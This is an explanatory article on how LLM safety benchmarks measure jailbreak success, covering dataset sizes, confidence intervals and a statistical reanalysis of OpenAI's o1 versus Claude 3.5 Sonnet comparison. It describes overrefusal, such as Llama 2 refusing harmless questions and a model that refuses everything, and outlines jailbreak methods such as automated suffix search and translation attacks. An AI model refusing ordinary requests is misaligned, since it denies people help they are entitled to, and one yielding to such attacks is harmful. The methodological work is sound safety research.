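# Standardising LLM safety benchmarks: dataset size, subsampling and documented implementation details

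## What is a safety benchmark, and why do its results fail to compare?

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on vast amounts of text to reply to the text it receives. Developers train most public models to refuse certain harmful requests, such as requests for working malware. A safety benchmark measures how reliably a model refuses such requests. It consists of a fixed set of prompts and a rule for scoring the model's answers as safe or unsafe. The result is usually the percentage of harmful requests to which the model gave a harmful answer.

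Researchers use these percentages to compare models and to test whether a new attack is stronger than earlier ones or a new defence offers any protection. These comparisons are valid only if the percentages measure the same thing, and often they don't. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) reviewed ten earlier papers on automated attacks and found at least nine different test set-ups. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) makes the fullest case that such differences now hold the field back.

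### One measurement from start to finish

*JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) includes a prompt requesting a phishing email that tricks people into giving away their login details. If a researcher wants to know whether a model will write this email, that model is the tested model (papers also say "victim model" or "target").

The researcher can send the harmful request unchanged or first apply an attack, a method of rewriting or adding to the request to try to get the model to answer it. A successful attack is called a jailbreak. People wrote the early attacks by hand. Later methods use a second language model to rephrase the request, or search automatically for text to append to it.

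Before a request reaches the tested model, software always wraps it in a chat template, the fixed text and control tokens that mark where each speaker's turn begins and ends. A system prompt, which contains instructions usually from the developer, may come before the request. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* that the user controls only one stretch of the resulting text. Whoever runs the model controls the rest, and in a research paper that is the experimenter.

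The next step is tokenisation, which cuts the text into numbered pieces called tokens. Automated attacks often work on the tokens directly, so they can produce sequences that would not occur in real use. Some sequences contain control tokens that no user can type, and others never arise because the tokeniser would merge their pieces into different tokens. Beyer and colleagues therefore count a sequence as admissible only if it can be produced by tokenising text that a user could submit.

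The model then computes a probability for every possible next token, picks one, appends it and repeats. With greedy decoding it always picks the most probable token, so the same prompt should give the same answer each time. Public chatbots mostly sample instead, and their answers vary. The experimenter also has to choose which copy of the model to run:

- the snapshot, one exact, dated version of a model that developers sell or share under a general name;
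- the quantisation, which stores the model's weights with fewer bits to save memory and slightly changes its behaviour;
- the inference engine, the software that runs the model and produces its answers.

Mazeika and colleagues found that, with the scoring method used in earlier papers, the maximum length allowed for a model's answer could change the final score by up to 30%. They fixed that length at 512 tokens.

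A judge then decides whether the answer counts as harmful. The judge may be a person, a classifier or another language model. The crudest method searches for stock refusal phrases and counts any answer without them as harmful, even if it is nonsense. In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) tried to reproduce an earlier paper's claim that translating requests into Scots Gaelic defeated OpenAI's GPT-4 43% of the time, and got mostly vacuous or incoherent answers. Model-based judges are better than phrase matching, but how much better is in dispute. Chao and colleagues measured 90.7% agreement between their best judge and a panel of experts, while *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports that leading judges do no better than chance, on average, on answers produced under attack.

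The last step is arithmetic. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of harmful requests for which the tested model gave an answer that the judge scored as harmful. If that happens for 37 requests out of 100, the ASR is 37%. Mazeika and colleagues write it, for one harmful behaviour $y$ and $N$ prompts $x_1, \dots, x_N$ designed to elicit it, as

$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c\big(f(x_i),\, y\big)$$

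where $f(x_i)$ is the model's answer and $c$ is the judge, which returns 1 for a success and 0 otherwise. The formula looks innocent, but $f$ contains the template, the snapshot, the decoding method and the length limit, and $c$ contains somebody's idea of harm. The number of attempts matters too. A single-trial score rests on one answer per request. A many-trial score counts a success if any of several answers is harmful, so it can only be equal or higher on the same model.

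The prompts, model settings, attack effort, number of attempts, judge and manner of reporting together make up the protocol. An ASR describes a model under one protocol, so papers that report an ASR without the protocol leave out most of what a reader needs to interpret it.

### The model that refuses everything

A model that declines every request has an attack success rate (ASR) of zero, the best possible score, but nobody would want to use it. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, call this result "safe-but-useless" and note that any defence can achieve it trivially.

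The milder form of this failure is overrefusal, refusing a harmless request because it looks harmful. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) tests for it with harmless questions that share vocabulary with dangerous ones. When asked where to buy a can of coke, Meta's Llama 2 replied that it could not help anyone obtain illegal substances. With its original system prompt, Llama 2 fully refused 38% of the 250 harmless questions and partly refused another 21.6%. A Mistral model fully or partly refused only four of them, but it complied with more of the unsafe prompts than any other model tested.

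That Mistral model would have scored nearly full marks on a test made only of harmless questions. To guard against this, Röttger and colleagues added 200 unsafe prompts, most of them small edits of the safe ones. For example, "kill a Python process" (stop a running computer program) becomes "kill a person". An ASR and an overrefusal rate should therefore be reported together, since a defence can improve either one by worsening the other.

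### The datasets and their sizes

The prompts come from a small number of public datasets. The table gives the sizes reported by the datasets' creators, except for CoCoNot, a dataset about when models should decline to comply. For CoCoNot, it gives the count from Beyer and colleagues. HarmfulQA comes from *Red-Teaming Large Language Models using Chain of Utterances for Safety-Alignment* (Bhardwaj and Poria, 2023).

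| Dataset | Harmful prompts | Harmless prompts | Who reports the size | Other counts and remarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 500 | none | Zou and colleagues | 520 in Souly and colleagues and Beyer and colleagues |
| HarmBench | 510 | none | Mazeika and colleagues | 400 are text only, the figure that Beyer and colleagues list; 110 include an image |
| JailbreakBench | 100 | 100 | Chao and colleagues | each harmless prompt matches the topic of a harmful one |
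| StrongREJECT | 313 | none | Souly and colleagues | |
| XSTest | 200 | 250 | Röttger and colleagues | |
| CoCoNot | 3,528 | 1,306 | Beyer and colleagues | focuses on refusals outside safety |
| HarmfulQA | 1,960 | none | Bhardwaj and Poria | 1,920 in Beyer and colleagues |

Some of the discrepancies are probably mistakes. Bhardwaj and Poria prompted OpenAI's ChatGPT for 20 questions on each of 100 subtopics, then dropped two subtopics that did not yield enough. That leaves 98 × 20 = 1,960 questions, so the figure of 1,920 looks like a copying error.

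HarmBench is a more instructive case because several different prompt counts are correct. Its 510 prompts consist of 200 plain requests, 100 that come with a passage of context, 100 that ask for copyrighted text and 110 with images. Mazeika and colleagues set aside 100 of the 510 for tuning, which leaves 410 for testing. Beyer and colleagues ran an experiment on the 300 text prompts that don't involve copyright. So a paper that reports "the ASR on HarmBench" could be using 510, 410, 400, 300 or 200 prompts, even before any subsampling, which means testing on only part of the prompts to save money or time. A benchmark's creators can reduce this problem by publishing a dev split, a small, predefined set of prompts meant for quick experiments and not for headline claims, so that everyone who subsamples can use the same prompts.

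The datasets also share prompts. Chao and colleagues took 18% of their harmful prompts from AdvBench and another 27% from HarmBench and the competition that preceded it. Souly and colleagues took about 10% of theirs from AdvBench. Good scores on two of these benchmarks are therefore not fully independent evidence.

### The precedent from image recognition

Research on image recognition had similar trouble earlier, and Beyer and colleagues rely on the comparison. In the early 2010s, researchers discovered that changes too small for a person to notice could make an image classifier, a program that names what a picture shows, give the wrong name. Researchers proposed many defences, and others kept breaking them after publication. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences accepted that year at ICLR, a leading machine learning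 conference. They broke six completely and one partially, under the same conditions in which each paper had claimed its defence worked.

Those conditions took the form of a norm-bounded threat model. A threat model states what the attacker may do. In this one the attacker may add any change $\delta$ to the picture as long as its size, according to a mathematical measure called a norm, stays within a limit:

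$$\|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon$$

The most common choice, the $\ell_\infty$ norm with $\varepsilon = 8/255$, lets each colour value in the picture change by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. A person still sees the same cat, so the classifier should still answer "cat". Its robust accuracy is the share of pictures that it names correctly under every permitted change. Nobody can check every permitted change, so researchers run attacks and report how many pictures the classifier still names correctly. The reported figure is therefore an upper bound on robust accuracy, and a weak attack makes a poor defence look robust.

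The field lacked a strong common attack, run by somebody other than the defence's inventors. A common threat model and common datasets don't quite explain its recovery, because five of the nine defences that Athalye and colleagues examined already used the same dataset of small pictures, CIFAR-10, with the same limit of about 8/255. The agreed limit let outsiders prove that the claims were wrong, but it did not stop researchers from making them. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) adds that later evaluations often broke such defences with standard attack protocols that already existed when the defences appeared.

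*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) introduced a shared test of robustness, with a public leaderboard that fixes the datasets and the limits on attacks. The organisers themselves run the same sequence of four attacks on every submitted model, aiming each attack at the pictures on which the previous ones failed. They also invite outsiders to attack the listed models and publish the worst result that anyone finds. For the top CIFAR-10 entry in the paper, the standard test gave a robust accuracy of 66.58% and the strongest known attack gave 66.56%, so the standard test had missed almost no known weakness. To keep the results reliable, Croce and colleagues excluded several kinds of defence, including any with built-in randomness, because no standard attack could test them dependably.

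The leaderboard, which covered more than 120 models by the time of the paper, made results comparable but did not make classifiers robust. Rando and colleagues describe even this small, well-defined problem as largely unsolved. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness? (2021)* criticises the benchmark, arguing that attacks at the standard limit alter pictures so much that simple software detects nearly all of them, which would stop the attacks in practice. Croce and colleagues themselves call resistance to small changes necessary but not sufficient for robustness.

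### Why text has no norm bound

Limiting how much an attacker may alter a picture works because the correct answer depends on the picture. A slightly altered picture of a cat still shows a cat, so the answer should stay the same, and the change can be measured against the original. Turning the cat into a dog would not be a valid attack, because the correct answer would change too. With jailbreaks, as Rando and colleagues explain, the requirement does not depend on the input, since the model should never produce the harmful answer, whatever the user types. Replacing the whole request with a long role-play is therefore a valid attack, and a rule that allowed only small edits would exclude many of the attacks that people really use.

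Counting edits would be a poor way to measure changes in meaning. Swapping a couple of words in the XSTest pair turns a routine computing question into one about murder, and a paraphrase can change every word of a request without changing its meaning.

Researchers lose the limit and also a useful check on whether an attack works. An attacker who may change a picture without restriction can always fool the classifier by replacing the picture. Athalye and colleagues therefore treat anything short of 100% success under unlimited changes as a sign that the attack is faulty. Schwinn and colleagues observed in 2025 that this test does not carry over to language models, because even unrestricted attacks often failed without a lot of manual work. Researchers therefore cannot tell from a low ASR alone whether the model is robust or the attack was weak.

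It is unclear which inputs should count as attacks. If a user pastes in a harmful text and asks the model to repeat it, a judge may well mark the output as harmful even though the user has learned nothing. Researchers also have no agreed measure of difficulty, so they rank models by how well they withstand existing attacks. The ranking therefore depends on who chose the attacks and how hard they tried.

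### The case for shared protocols

Rando and colleagues conclude that the problems are now harder to define, solve and evaluate, and that another decade of work may bring little progress. Schwinn and colleagues see the same difficulties but propose that researchers define smaller problems that they can measure. Beyer and colleagues, four of whom also co-wrote the Schwinn paper, focus on the measurement itself.

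In a position paper published by the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, Beyer and colleagues argue that small datasets, inconsistent methods and unreliable evaluation set-ups add so much noise and bias that attacks and defences sometimes can't be compared fairly, which slows progress. They recommend larger, high-quality benchmarks and an end to ad-hoc subsampling, with small predefined splits where a full run is too expensive. They also want researchers to standardise and document details such as quantisation, tokenisation and chat templates. Comparisons between attacks should hold either the effort or the success rate constant, and papers on defences should always report overrefusal alongside safety. For scoring, they recommend several judges plus manual checks, and many sampled answers instead of a single greedy one. They ask conferences to set mandatory reproducibility rules for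 this subfield, and reviewers to reject papers that ignore them. They concede that small datasets let poorly funded groups work quickly, and that machine learning has often advanced using flawed metrics. Their case therefore depends on how large the noise is compared with the differences researchers want to detect, and on whether shared rules would reduce it at a price academic groups can afford.

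## How many prompts does it take to tell two models apart?

If one model gives harmful answers to 10 of 100 prompts and another to 15, the second looks less safe. But a different 100 prompts of the same kind might have reversed the order. Standard statistics can estimate how much an attack success rate (ASR) would vary between such sets of prompts, and therefore how seriously to take the gap.

### The uncertainty in a single score

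Assume that a model has some unknown underlying rate $p$ of harmful answers, and that the $n$ prompts in a benchmark are random, independent draws from a large pool of similar prompts. The number of harmful answers $k$ then follows a binomial distribution, just like the number of heads in $n$ tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability $p$. The measured ASR is $\hat p = k/n$, and its standard error, the typical distance between the measured and the underlying rate, is approximately

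$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\hat p\,(1-\hat p)}{n}}$$

Because $n$ sits under a square root, halving the error takes four times as many prompts.

Beyer and colleagues give the example of 75 successful jailbreaks in 150 prompts. The standard error is 4.08 percentage points, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 41.7% to 58.3%. A paper that reports this result as "an ASR of 50%" has therefore shown only that the rate is probably within that range.

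That is a Clopper–Pearson interval, calculated from the binomial distribution. Its lower end is the value of $p$ at which 75 or more successes would have a probability of 2.5%, and its upper end is the value at which 75 or fewer would have that probability. If researchers repeated the experiment many times, at least 95% of such intervals would contain the true rate. Beyer and colleagues introduce the interval with the words "given a uniform prior", the assumption that all rates are initially equally likely, but its calculation doesn't require a prior. Starting from a uniform prior gives a slightly narrower Bayesian interval, from 0.421 to 0.579.

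A score of zero needs care because developers of well-defended models like to report it. A model with underlying rate $p$ refuses all of 100 prompts with probability $(1-p)^{100}$, which falls to 2.5% at $p = 3.6\%$. So zero successes in 100 prompts gives an interval from 0 to 3.6%. This rules out a rate of 5% but not 3%, at which the model would answer about 30,000 of every million such requests. The model would have to refuse all of 368 prompts to bring the upper end below 1%.

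Evaluators who report error bars usually calculate them by adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors. This approximation relies on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent results approximately follows a bell curve. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends it for language model tests in general. But if a model refuses all 100 prompts, there are zero successes, so the formula gives a standard error of zero and the interval shrinks to a single point, even though 100 refusals don't prove that the model is perfectly safe.

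In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals With Fewer Than a Few Hundred Datapoints*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated 80,000 test results from models whose true rates they had set, with 3 to 100 questions per test. They then counted how often each kind of confidence interval contained the true rate. At 100 questions, 95% intervals based on the central limit theorem (CLT) contained it 92.5% of the time, and they did worse with fewer questions. Intervals from the bootstrap, which repeatedly redraws results from the observed ones, also contained it less than 95% of the time. Bowyer and colleagues recommend either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, an older formula that stays accurate in small samples. They consider the Clopper–Pearson interval safe but wider than necessary.

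The shortfall can exceed 2.5 points for strong defences, because they produce rates near zero, whereas the true rates in that simulation were spread evenly between 0 and 1. For a model with a true rate of 2% and a benchmark of 100 prompts, the binomial formula gives a 13% chance of no harmful answers, and the shortcut's interval contains the true rate only about 87% of the time. Bowyer and colleagues do not object to the shortcut for benchmarks with thousands of questions, but most public safety benchmarks have between 100 and 500, and the better intervals take one line of code.

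### The smallest gap that a benchmark can reveal

A comparison involves two uncertain scores, and their errors combine:

$$\mathrm{SE}_{A-B} = \sqrt{\mathrm{SE}_A^2 + \mathrm{SE}_B^2}$$

Two scores with an error of four points each therefore differ by an amount with an error of nearly six points.

Before running a test, a researcher can work out how many prompts it needs. The usual convention accepts a 5% risk of announcing a difference where none exists, and asks for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of a given size. That second figure is the power of the test. If the true rates are $p_A$ and $p_B$, the number of prompts for each model is about

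$$n = (1.96 + 0.84)^2\;\frac{p_A(1-p_A) + p_B(1-p_B)}{(p_A - p_B)^2}$$

where 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and 0.84 from the 80% power. Separating 10% from 15% takes about 680 prompts per model, and separating 50% from 60% takes just under 390. The gap enters as a square, so a gap half as wide needs roughly four times as many prompts.

Solving the same formula for the difference between models gives the smallest difference each public dataset can detect with 80% power. The table assumes that each model answers each prompt once and that the two models' results are independent.

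| Dataset | Harmful prompts | Detectable rise from an ASR of 10% | Detectable gap around 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| JailbreakBench | 100 | to 25% | 19 points |
| StrongREJECT | 313 | to 18% | 11 points |
| HarmBench (text only) | 400 | to 17% | 10 points |
| AdvBench | 520 | to 16% | 9 points |
| CoCoNot | 3,528 | to 12% | 3 points |

Only the last of these, CoCoNot, could reliably separate a rate of 10% from one of 15%, and it mostly concerns refusals outside safety. The others usually have too few prompts to support a claim of a five-point improvement based on a single benchmark.

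Beyer and colleagues concede that small datasets can be enough when the effect is large. They cite Andriushchenko and colleagues, who used 50 prompts to show that attacks adapted to each model succeed very often. If an attack succeeds on all 50, the Clopper–Pearson interval runs from 93% to 100%, which is enough to show that a defence has failed. But small datasets are poor at ranking two models that both mostly work, a comparison developers increasingly need.

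### OpenAI's comparison of o1 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet

Beyer and colleagues tested this concern on a prominent result. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (December 2024) presented a training method that teaches a model the text of its safety rules and has it reason about them before answering. OpenAI had trained its o1 model this way and reported that it achieved a "Pareto improvement" over other leading models. The term requires only a gain on at least one measure without a loss on any other, but OpenAI claimed that o1 was better at both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. The published chart measured the first with StrongREJECT and the second with the 250 harmless prompts of XSTest.

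The chart did not give counts, so Beyer and colleagues estimated them by counting pixels. They compared o1 with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet using a z-test, which divides the gap between the two models' rates by its standard error and converts the result into a p-value. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if both models had the same underlying rate. By convention, researchers call a gap significant if the p-value is below 0.05.

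| Test | o1 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gap | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrongREJECT, automated judge | 274 of 313 | 247 of 313 | 8.6 points | about 0.004 |
| XSTest | 232 of 250 | 222 of 250 | 4.0 points | about 0.12 |
| StrongREJECT, human labels | 92% | 90% | 2 points | about 0.38 |

On the automated scores, o1 was significantly better at refusing harmful requests, but its lead on harmless requests could easily have been due to chance. The claim depends on both leads, so Beyer and colleagues conclude that the two public datasets could not support it alone. They add that the paper's findings remain sound because OpenAI also tested on larger internal datasets.

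XSTest was too small to tell these two models apart reliably. If their true rates were 88.8% and 92.8%, as measured, a test with 250 prompts would find the difference significant only about one time in three. Raising that chance to 80% would take about 820 prompts. Claims about two measures at once are harder to establish, because two independent tests with 80% power each have only a 64% chance of both succeeding.

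A p-value of 0.12 doesn't show the models are equal either. With the Bayesian method that Bowyer and colleagues recommend for comparing two models, the XSTest counts give a probability of about 94% that o1 really refuses fewer harmless requests. A buyer choosing between the models might reasonably act on that, but a paper announcing a new state of the art should probably meet a stricter standard.

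OpenAI's chart included error bars of one standard deviation, estimated with 1,000 bootstrap trials. Such bars cover the true value only about two-thirds of the time. For the XSTest counts, they would extend about 1.6 points either side of o1's score and 2.0 points either side of Claude's. The scores are 4.0 points apart, so the bars would not quite touch. A reader who takes separate bars as proof of a difference would have reached the opposite conclusion from the z-test.

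It is also unclear whether 274 and 247 are counts. The chart reports goodness@0.1, which *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) describes as a model's safety against the top 10% of jailbreak techniques for each prompt. If that involves averaging several answers, a prompt can score, say, 0.7 instead of 0 or 1. Miller notes that the yes/no formula overstates the uncertainty of fractional scores, so the true p-value for StrongREJECT could be lower than 0.004.

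Replacing the automated judge's labels with human ones makes a bigger difference. When people judged the StrongREJECT answers in a check reported in OpenAI's paper, the gap shrank from 8.6 points to 2. Beyer and colleagues point out that the automated judge had understated Claude's safety by 11.1 points and o1's by only 4.5. Adding prompts doesn't reduce an error that is larger for one model than for the other, so a larger dataset would only have made the wrong gap look more certain.

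Assuming 313 human-labelled answers per model, the 95% interval for the gap between Claude and o1 runs from about 2.5 points in Claude's favour to 6.5 points in o1's. The labels are therefore compatible with a real advantage for o1 but don't establish one. Detecting a true gap between 90% and 92% with 80% power would take about 3,200 prompts per model, ten times as many as StrongREJECT has.

### Both models answered the same prompts

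The z-test in the reanalysis tends to overstate the uncertainty because it treats the two sets of results as independent, as if each model had faced its own random selection of prompts. But o1 and Claude answered the same prompts. Some prompts are harder than others for nearly every model, so giving both models the same ones removes some of the chance variation from the comparison.

McNemar's test is the standard remedy for yes/no results in pairs. It sets aside every prompt on which both models succeeded or both failed, since those prompts contain no information about which model is better. What remains are the prompts on which only one model failed. If the models were equally good, each of these would be like a coin toss, equally likely to go against either model. Let $b$ be the number of prompts that only the first model got wrong and $c$ the number that only the second got wrong. The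 test statistic is

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}$$

and the difference is significant at the 5% level if this exceeds 3.84. With few such prompts it is safer to compute the coin-toss probabilities exactly. In the exact version at least six one-sided failures are necessary, all by the same model, because five coin tosses come out all the same 6% of the time.

On XSTest, o1 wrongly refused 18 prompts and Claude 28. Suppose that both models wrongly refused the same $s$ prompts. Then o1 alone failed on $18 - s$ and Claude alone on $28 - s$. The difference is always 10, but the total shrinks as the overlap grows:

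$$\chi^2 = \frac{10^2}{46 - 2s}$$

| Shared errors | Only o1 failed | Only Claude failed | p-value, standard test | p-value, exact test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 | 26 | 0.123 | 0.164 |
| 10 | 8 | 18 | 0.0499 | 0.076 |
| 13 | 5 | 15 | 0.025 | 0.041 |
| 18 | 0 | 10 | 0.002 | 0.002 |

If the two models made errors independently, they would share about two by chance, and the standard test would give almost the same p-value as Beyer and colleagues calculated. The XSTest gap becomes significant on the standard test if Claude also made at least ten of o1's 18 mistakes, and on the exact test if it made at least thirteen of them.

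That much overlap is quite possible. It corresponds to a correlation of about 0.4 to 0.5 between the models' results. Miller expects positive correlations even between unrelated models, and uses 0.5 in an illustrative calculation. XSTest's harmless prompts also use words that sound dangerous, which could cause different models to fail on the same prompts. But a bar chart doesn't show the overlap, so the verdict that the XSTest gap is inconclusive is provisional. Anyone with the models' answers to the individual prompts could settle the question in minutes.

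Pairing matters much less for the other two results. On StrongREJECT, the automated judge counted 39 failures for o1 and 66 for Claude. Even if the models had no failures in common, McNemar's test would give a p-value of about 0.008, so o1's lead is significant whatever the overlap. The human labels imply about 25 failures for o1 and 31 for Claude. That gap would be significant under the exact test only if Claude also failed on all 25 of the prompts that o1 failed, which is implausible. The most worrying finding of the reanalysis, that the safety advantage loses its significance when people do the judging, therefore still holds under the paired test.

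In general, a paper should publish the score for every prompt, or at least a table of how often the models failed together and separately. With only the totals, later researchers can run only the weaker test. Miller also asks authors to report the differences between pairs of models, with their standard errors and correlations.

### Several answers to each prompt

Many models give a different answer each time, so part of the noise comes from the answers and not from the choice of prompts. Miller separates the two. Let $x_i$ be the model's average score on prompt $i$ over many attempts, and $\sigma_i^2$ the variance of a single attempt around that average. If a researcher samples $K$ answers to each of $n$ prompts and averages them, the variance of the final score is

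$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\mu) = \frac{1}{n}\left(\mathrm{Var}(x) + \frac{\mathbb{E}[\sigma_i^2]}{K}\right)$$

Sampling more answers per prompt reduces only the variance from randomness in the model's answers, while adding prompts also reduces the variance from differences between prompts. In Miller's example, the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across prompts. Compared with one answer per prompt, two answers cut the total variance by a third, four cut it by half, and no number can cut it by more than two thirds. If a model always refuses some prompts and always answers the others, extra answers don't reduce the variance.

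An evaluator who treats ten answers to each of 100 prompts as 1,000 independent results will get a binomial confidence interval that is much too narrow, because answers to the same prompt are not independent. The evaluator should first average the answers for each prompt, then compute the standard error from the 100 averages. Many-trial scoring, which counts a prompt as a failure if any answer is harmful, measures a different quantity from the average rate of harmful answers.

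The formula also shows that, with one random answer per prompt, the binomial variance already includes the noise from sampling answers. Beyer and colleagues are therefore wrong to give this noise as one reason why real uncertainty is probably higher than their interval for 75 successes in 150 prompts. Their other reason, that real requests may differ from the benchmark's prompts, is valid, and no interval computed from the benchmark accounts for it.

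In safety tests, sampling more answers to each prompt can take much less compute than adding prompts. GCG, the attack by Zou and colleagues that searches for text to append to a request, needs 256,000 forward passes (single runs of the model) per prompt at its default settings, according to Beyer and colleagues. Generating a 500-token answer takes 500 passes. Sampling nine more answers to a finished attack prompt would therefore add less than 2% to the compute, whereas each new prompt means running the whole search again.

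Most jailbreak papers can't use this method because they test with greedy decoding, which gives the same answer every time. Miller advises against making a model less random just to reduce noise. If a model answers a yes/no question correctly 60% of the time, greedy decoding turns that into 100%, and it turns 40% into 0%. In Miller's example, this triples the variance between questions, from 1/12 to 1/4. The score can also shift, and in another example a true average of 67% becomes 75%. In a safety test, a prompt that draws a harmful answer three times in ten may count as safe under greedy decoding, although users of the public product would see those harmful answers.

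Miller combines pairing and repeated answers in one formula for the number of prompts:

$$n = \left(z_{\alpha/2} + z_\beta\right)^2\;\frac{\omega^2 + \sigma_A^2/K_A + \sigma_B^2/K_B}{\delta^2}$$

Here $\delta$ is the gap to detect, and the two $z$ values are 1.96 and 0.84. The term $\omega^2$ is the variance across prompts of the difference between the two models' average scores on each prompt, so it is smaller when the same prompts tend to be hard for both models. The other two terms are the noise in each model's answers. For a gap of three points, Miller sets $\omega^2 = 1/9$ and the answer noise to zero, which gives 969 questions. This is the basis for the advice that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000.

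That figure needs two adjustments before it applies to safety benchmarks. First, the value 1/9 comes from an arithmetic slip. Miller assumes a correlation of 0.5, which gives 1/12 and about 730 questions, while 1/9 would correspond to a correlation of one third. The second adjustment is larger and raises the requirement. Zero answer noise is realistic only if the evaluator can read the model's exact probability of giving the right answer, as in some multiple-choice tests, whereas a safety benchmark scores whole written answers. With the noise level that Miller uses elsewhere, 1/6 per model, and one answer per prompt, detecting a three-point gap takes between 3,600 and 3,900 prompts. With ten answers per prompt, it takes between 1,000 and 1,300. A benchmark of about 1,000 prompts can therefore detect a three-point gap only if researchers compare models prompt by prompt and sample repeatedly.

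All these numbers assume independent prompts, and near-duplicates push the requirement up.

### These prompts, or all prompts like them

On the 250 harmless prompts of XSTest, o1 gave ten more acceptable answers than Claude. If each model always answers a given prompt the same way, that difference is exact for those 250 prompts. It is uncertain only as an estimate of how the models would differ on other prompts.

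Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) make this distinction central to *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (AI 800-3), a February 2026 report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). They define benchmark accuracy as performance on the fixed set of questions and generalized accuracy as performance on all potential questions similar to them. For benchmark accuracy, the only uncertainty comes from randomness in the answers, so the usual formula for error bars gives intervals that are too wide. The formula is valid for generalized accuracy, and evaluators can narrow the interval by running more trials per question. Some pairs of models differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, according to *New Report*, a summary on NIST's website.

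Claims such as "o1 is safer than Claude" are about generalized accuracy, so they need the wider intervals. A developer who only wants to know whether an update changed a model's behaviour on a fixed list of dangerous requests can use the narrower ones. Papers rarely specify which they mean, and two papers could correctly report very different error bars for the same results.

To estimate generalized accuracy more precisely, Keller and colleagues use generalized linear mixed models, a family of statistical models that other sciences have used for a long time. In a simple version, the probability $p_{ij}$ that model $i$ answers question $j$ correctly depends on the model's ability $a_i$ and the question's difficulty $d_j$:

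$$\log\frac{p_{ij}}{1-p_{ij}} = a_i - d_j$$

The evaluator treats the questions' difficulties as random draws from a common distribution, usually a bell curve, and estimates its spread along with the models' abilities. Results from every tested model help estimate how hard each question is, which makes the ability estimates more precise. Keller and colleagues tried this approach on 22 leading models and three benchmarks, and in many cases it gave similar scores to simple averaging but narrower intervals.

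The gain in precision requires extra assumptions, for example about the shape of that distribution. The simple version above also assumes that a question that is hard for one model is relatively hard for the others. Jailbreaks could easily violate that assumption, since an attack tuned to one model may not work on another. The three benchmarks in the NIST report test knowledge and reasoning, so it is still unclear whether safety testing would see the same gain.

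The statistical models would help with planning a safety test because they separate variation in scores between questions from inconsistency on the same question. The tested models averaged roughly 83% on two sets of reasoning problems, one about simple tables and one about logical fallacies. NIST found that their answers to any single problem were more consistent in the table set, but that scores differed more from one problem to another. An evaluator with money for another thousand answers would therefore gain more from new questions in the table set, and from repeated answers to the same questions in the fallacy set.

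## Is a larger dataset a better one?

HarmfulQA has 1,960 harmful questions, but Beyer and colleagues describe it as highly repetitive. In their example, 20 questions all ask how to use cultural studies for some harmful end. A model that refuses one of these will probably refuse the rest, so the other 19 answers add little information.

The repetition comes from how Bhardwaj and Poria built the dataset. They had ChatGPT write the 20 harmful questions on each subtopic in a single conversation, one per turn. They did this to reduce duplicates, but nothing stopped ChatGPT from reusing a sentence pattern. Shaikh, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On Second Thought, Let's Not Think Step by Step!*, also used a language model to write harmful questions. They flagged any whose wording overlapped too much with another's, reviewed those by hand, and kept generating until they had 200. Their dataset,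 HarmfulQ, is about a tenth of the size of Bhardwaj and Poria's, but it may not contain much less information.

### What a group of similar prompts is worth

Statisticians call a group of related items a cluster. Suppose that a dataset has $n$ prompts in equal clusters of $m$, and that a model's scores on two prompts from the same cluster have a correlation of $r$. The effective sample size, the number of unrelated prompts that would give an equally precise average, is

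$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\,r}$$

The denominator is called the design effect. If $r = 0$, every prompt counts in full. If $r = 1$, the model treats all prompts in a cluster alike, so each cluster counts as a single prompt.

HarmfulQA has 1,960 prompts in 98 clusters of 20. With an assumed correlation of 0.5 within clusters, the design effect is $1 + 19 \times 0.5 = 10.5$, which leaves about 187 effective prompts (or 183, using Beyer and colleagues' count of 1,920). The table shows how the effective number of prompts changes with the assumed correlation.

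| Correlation within a subtopic | Effective prompts | 95% margin around an ASR of 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,960 | ±2.2 points |
| 0.1 | 676 | ±3.8 points |
| 0.3 | 293 | ±5.7 points |
| 0.5 | 187 | ±7.2 points |
| 1 | 98 | ±9.9 points |

An evaluator who has a model's actual scores doesn't need to assume a correlation. Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which estimate the effect of the clusters from the data:

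$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{clustered}} \approx \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{c} D_c^2}$$

To get $D_c$, the evaluator subtracts the overall average from each score in cluster $c$ and adds up the results. The differences mostly cancel if the scores in a cluster are unrelated, but they accumulate and increase the error if the scores all lie on the same side of the average. With clusters of equal size $m$, $D_c^2$ is on average $m\,(1+(m-1)\,r)$ times the variance of a single score. There are $n/m$ clusters, so the squared error is the ordinary one multiplied by the design effect.

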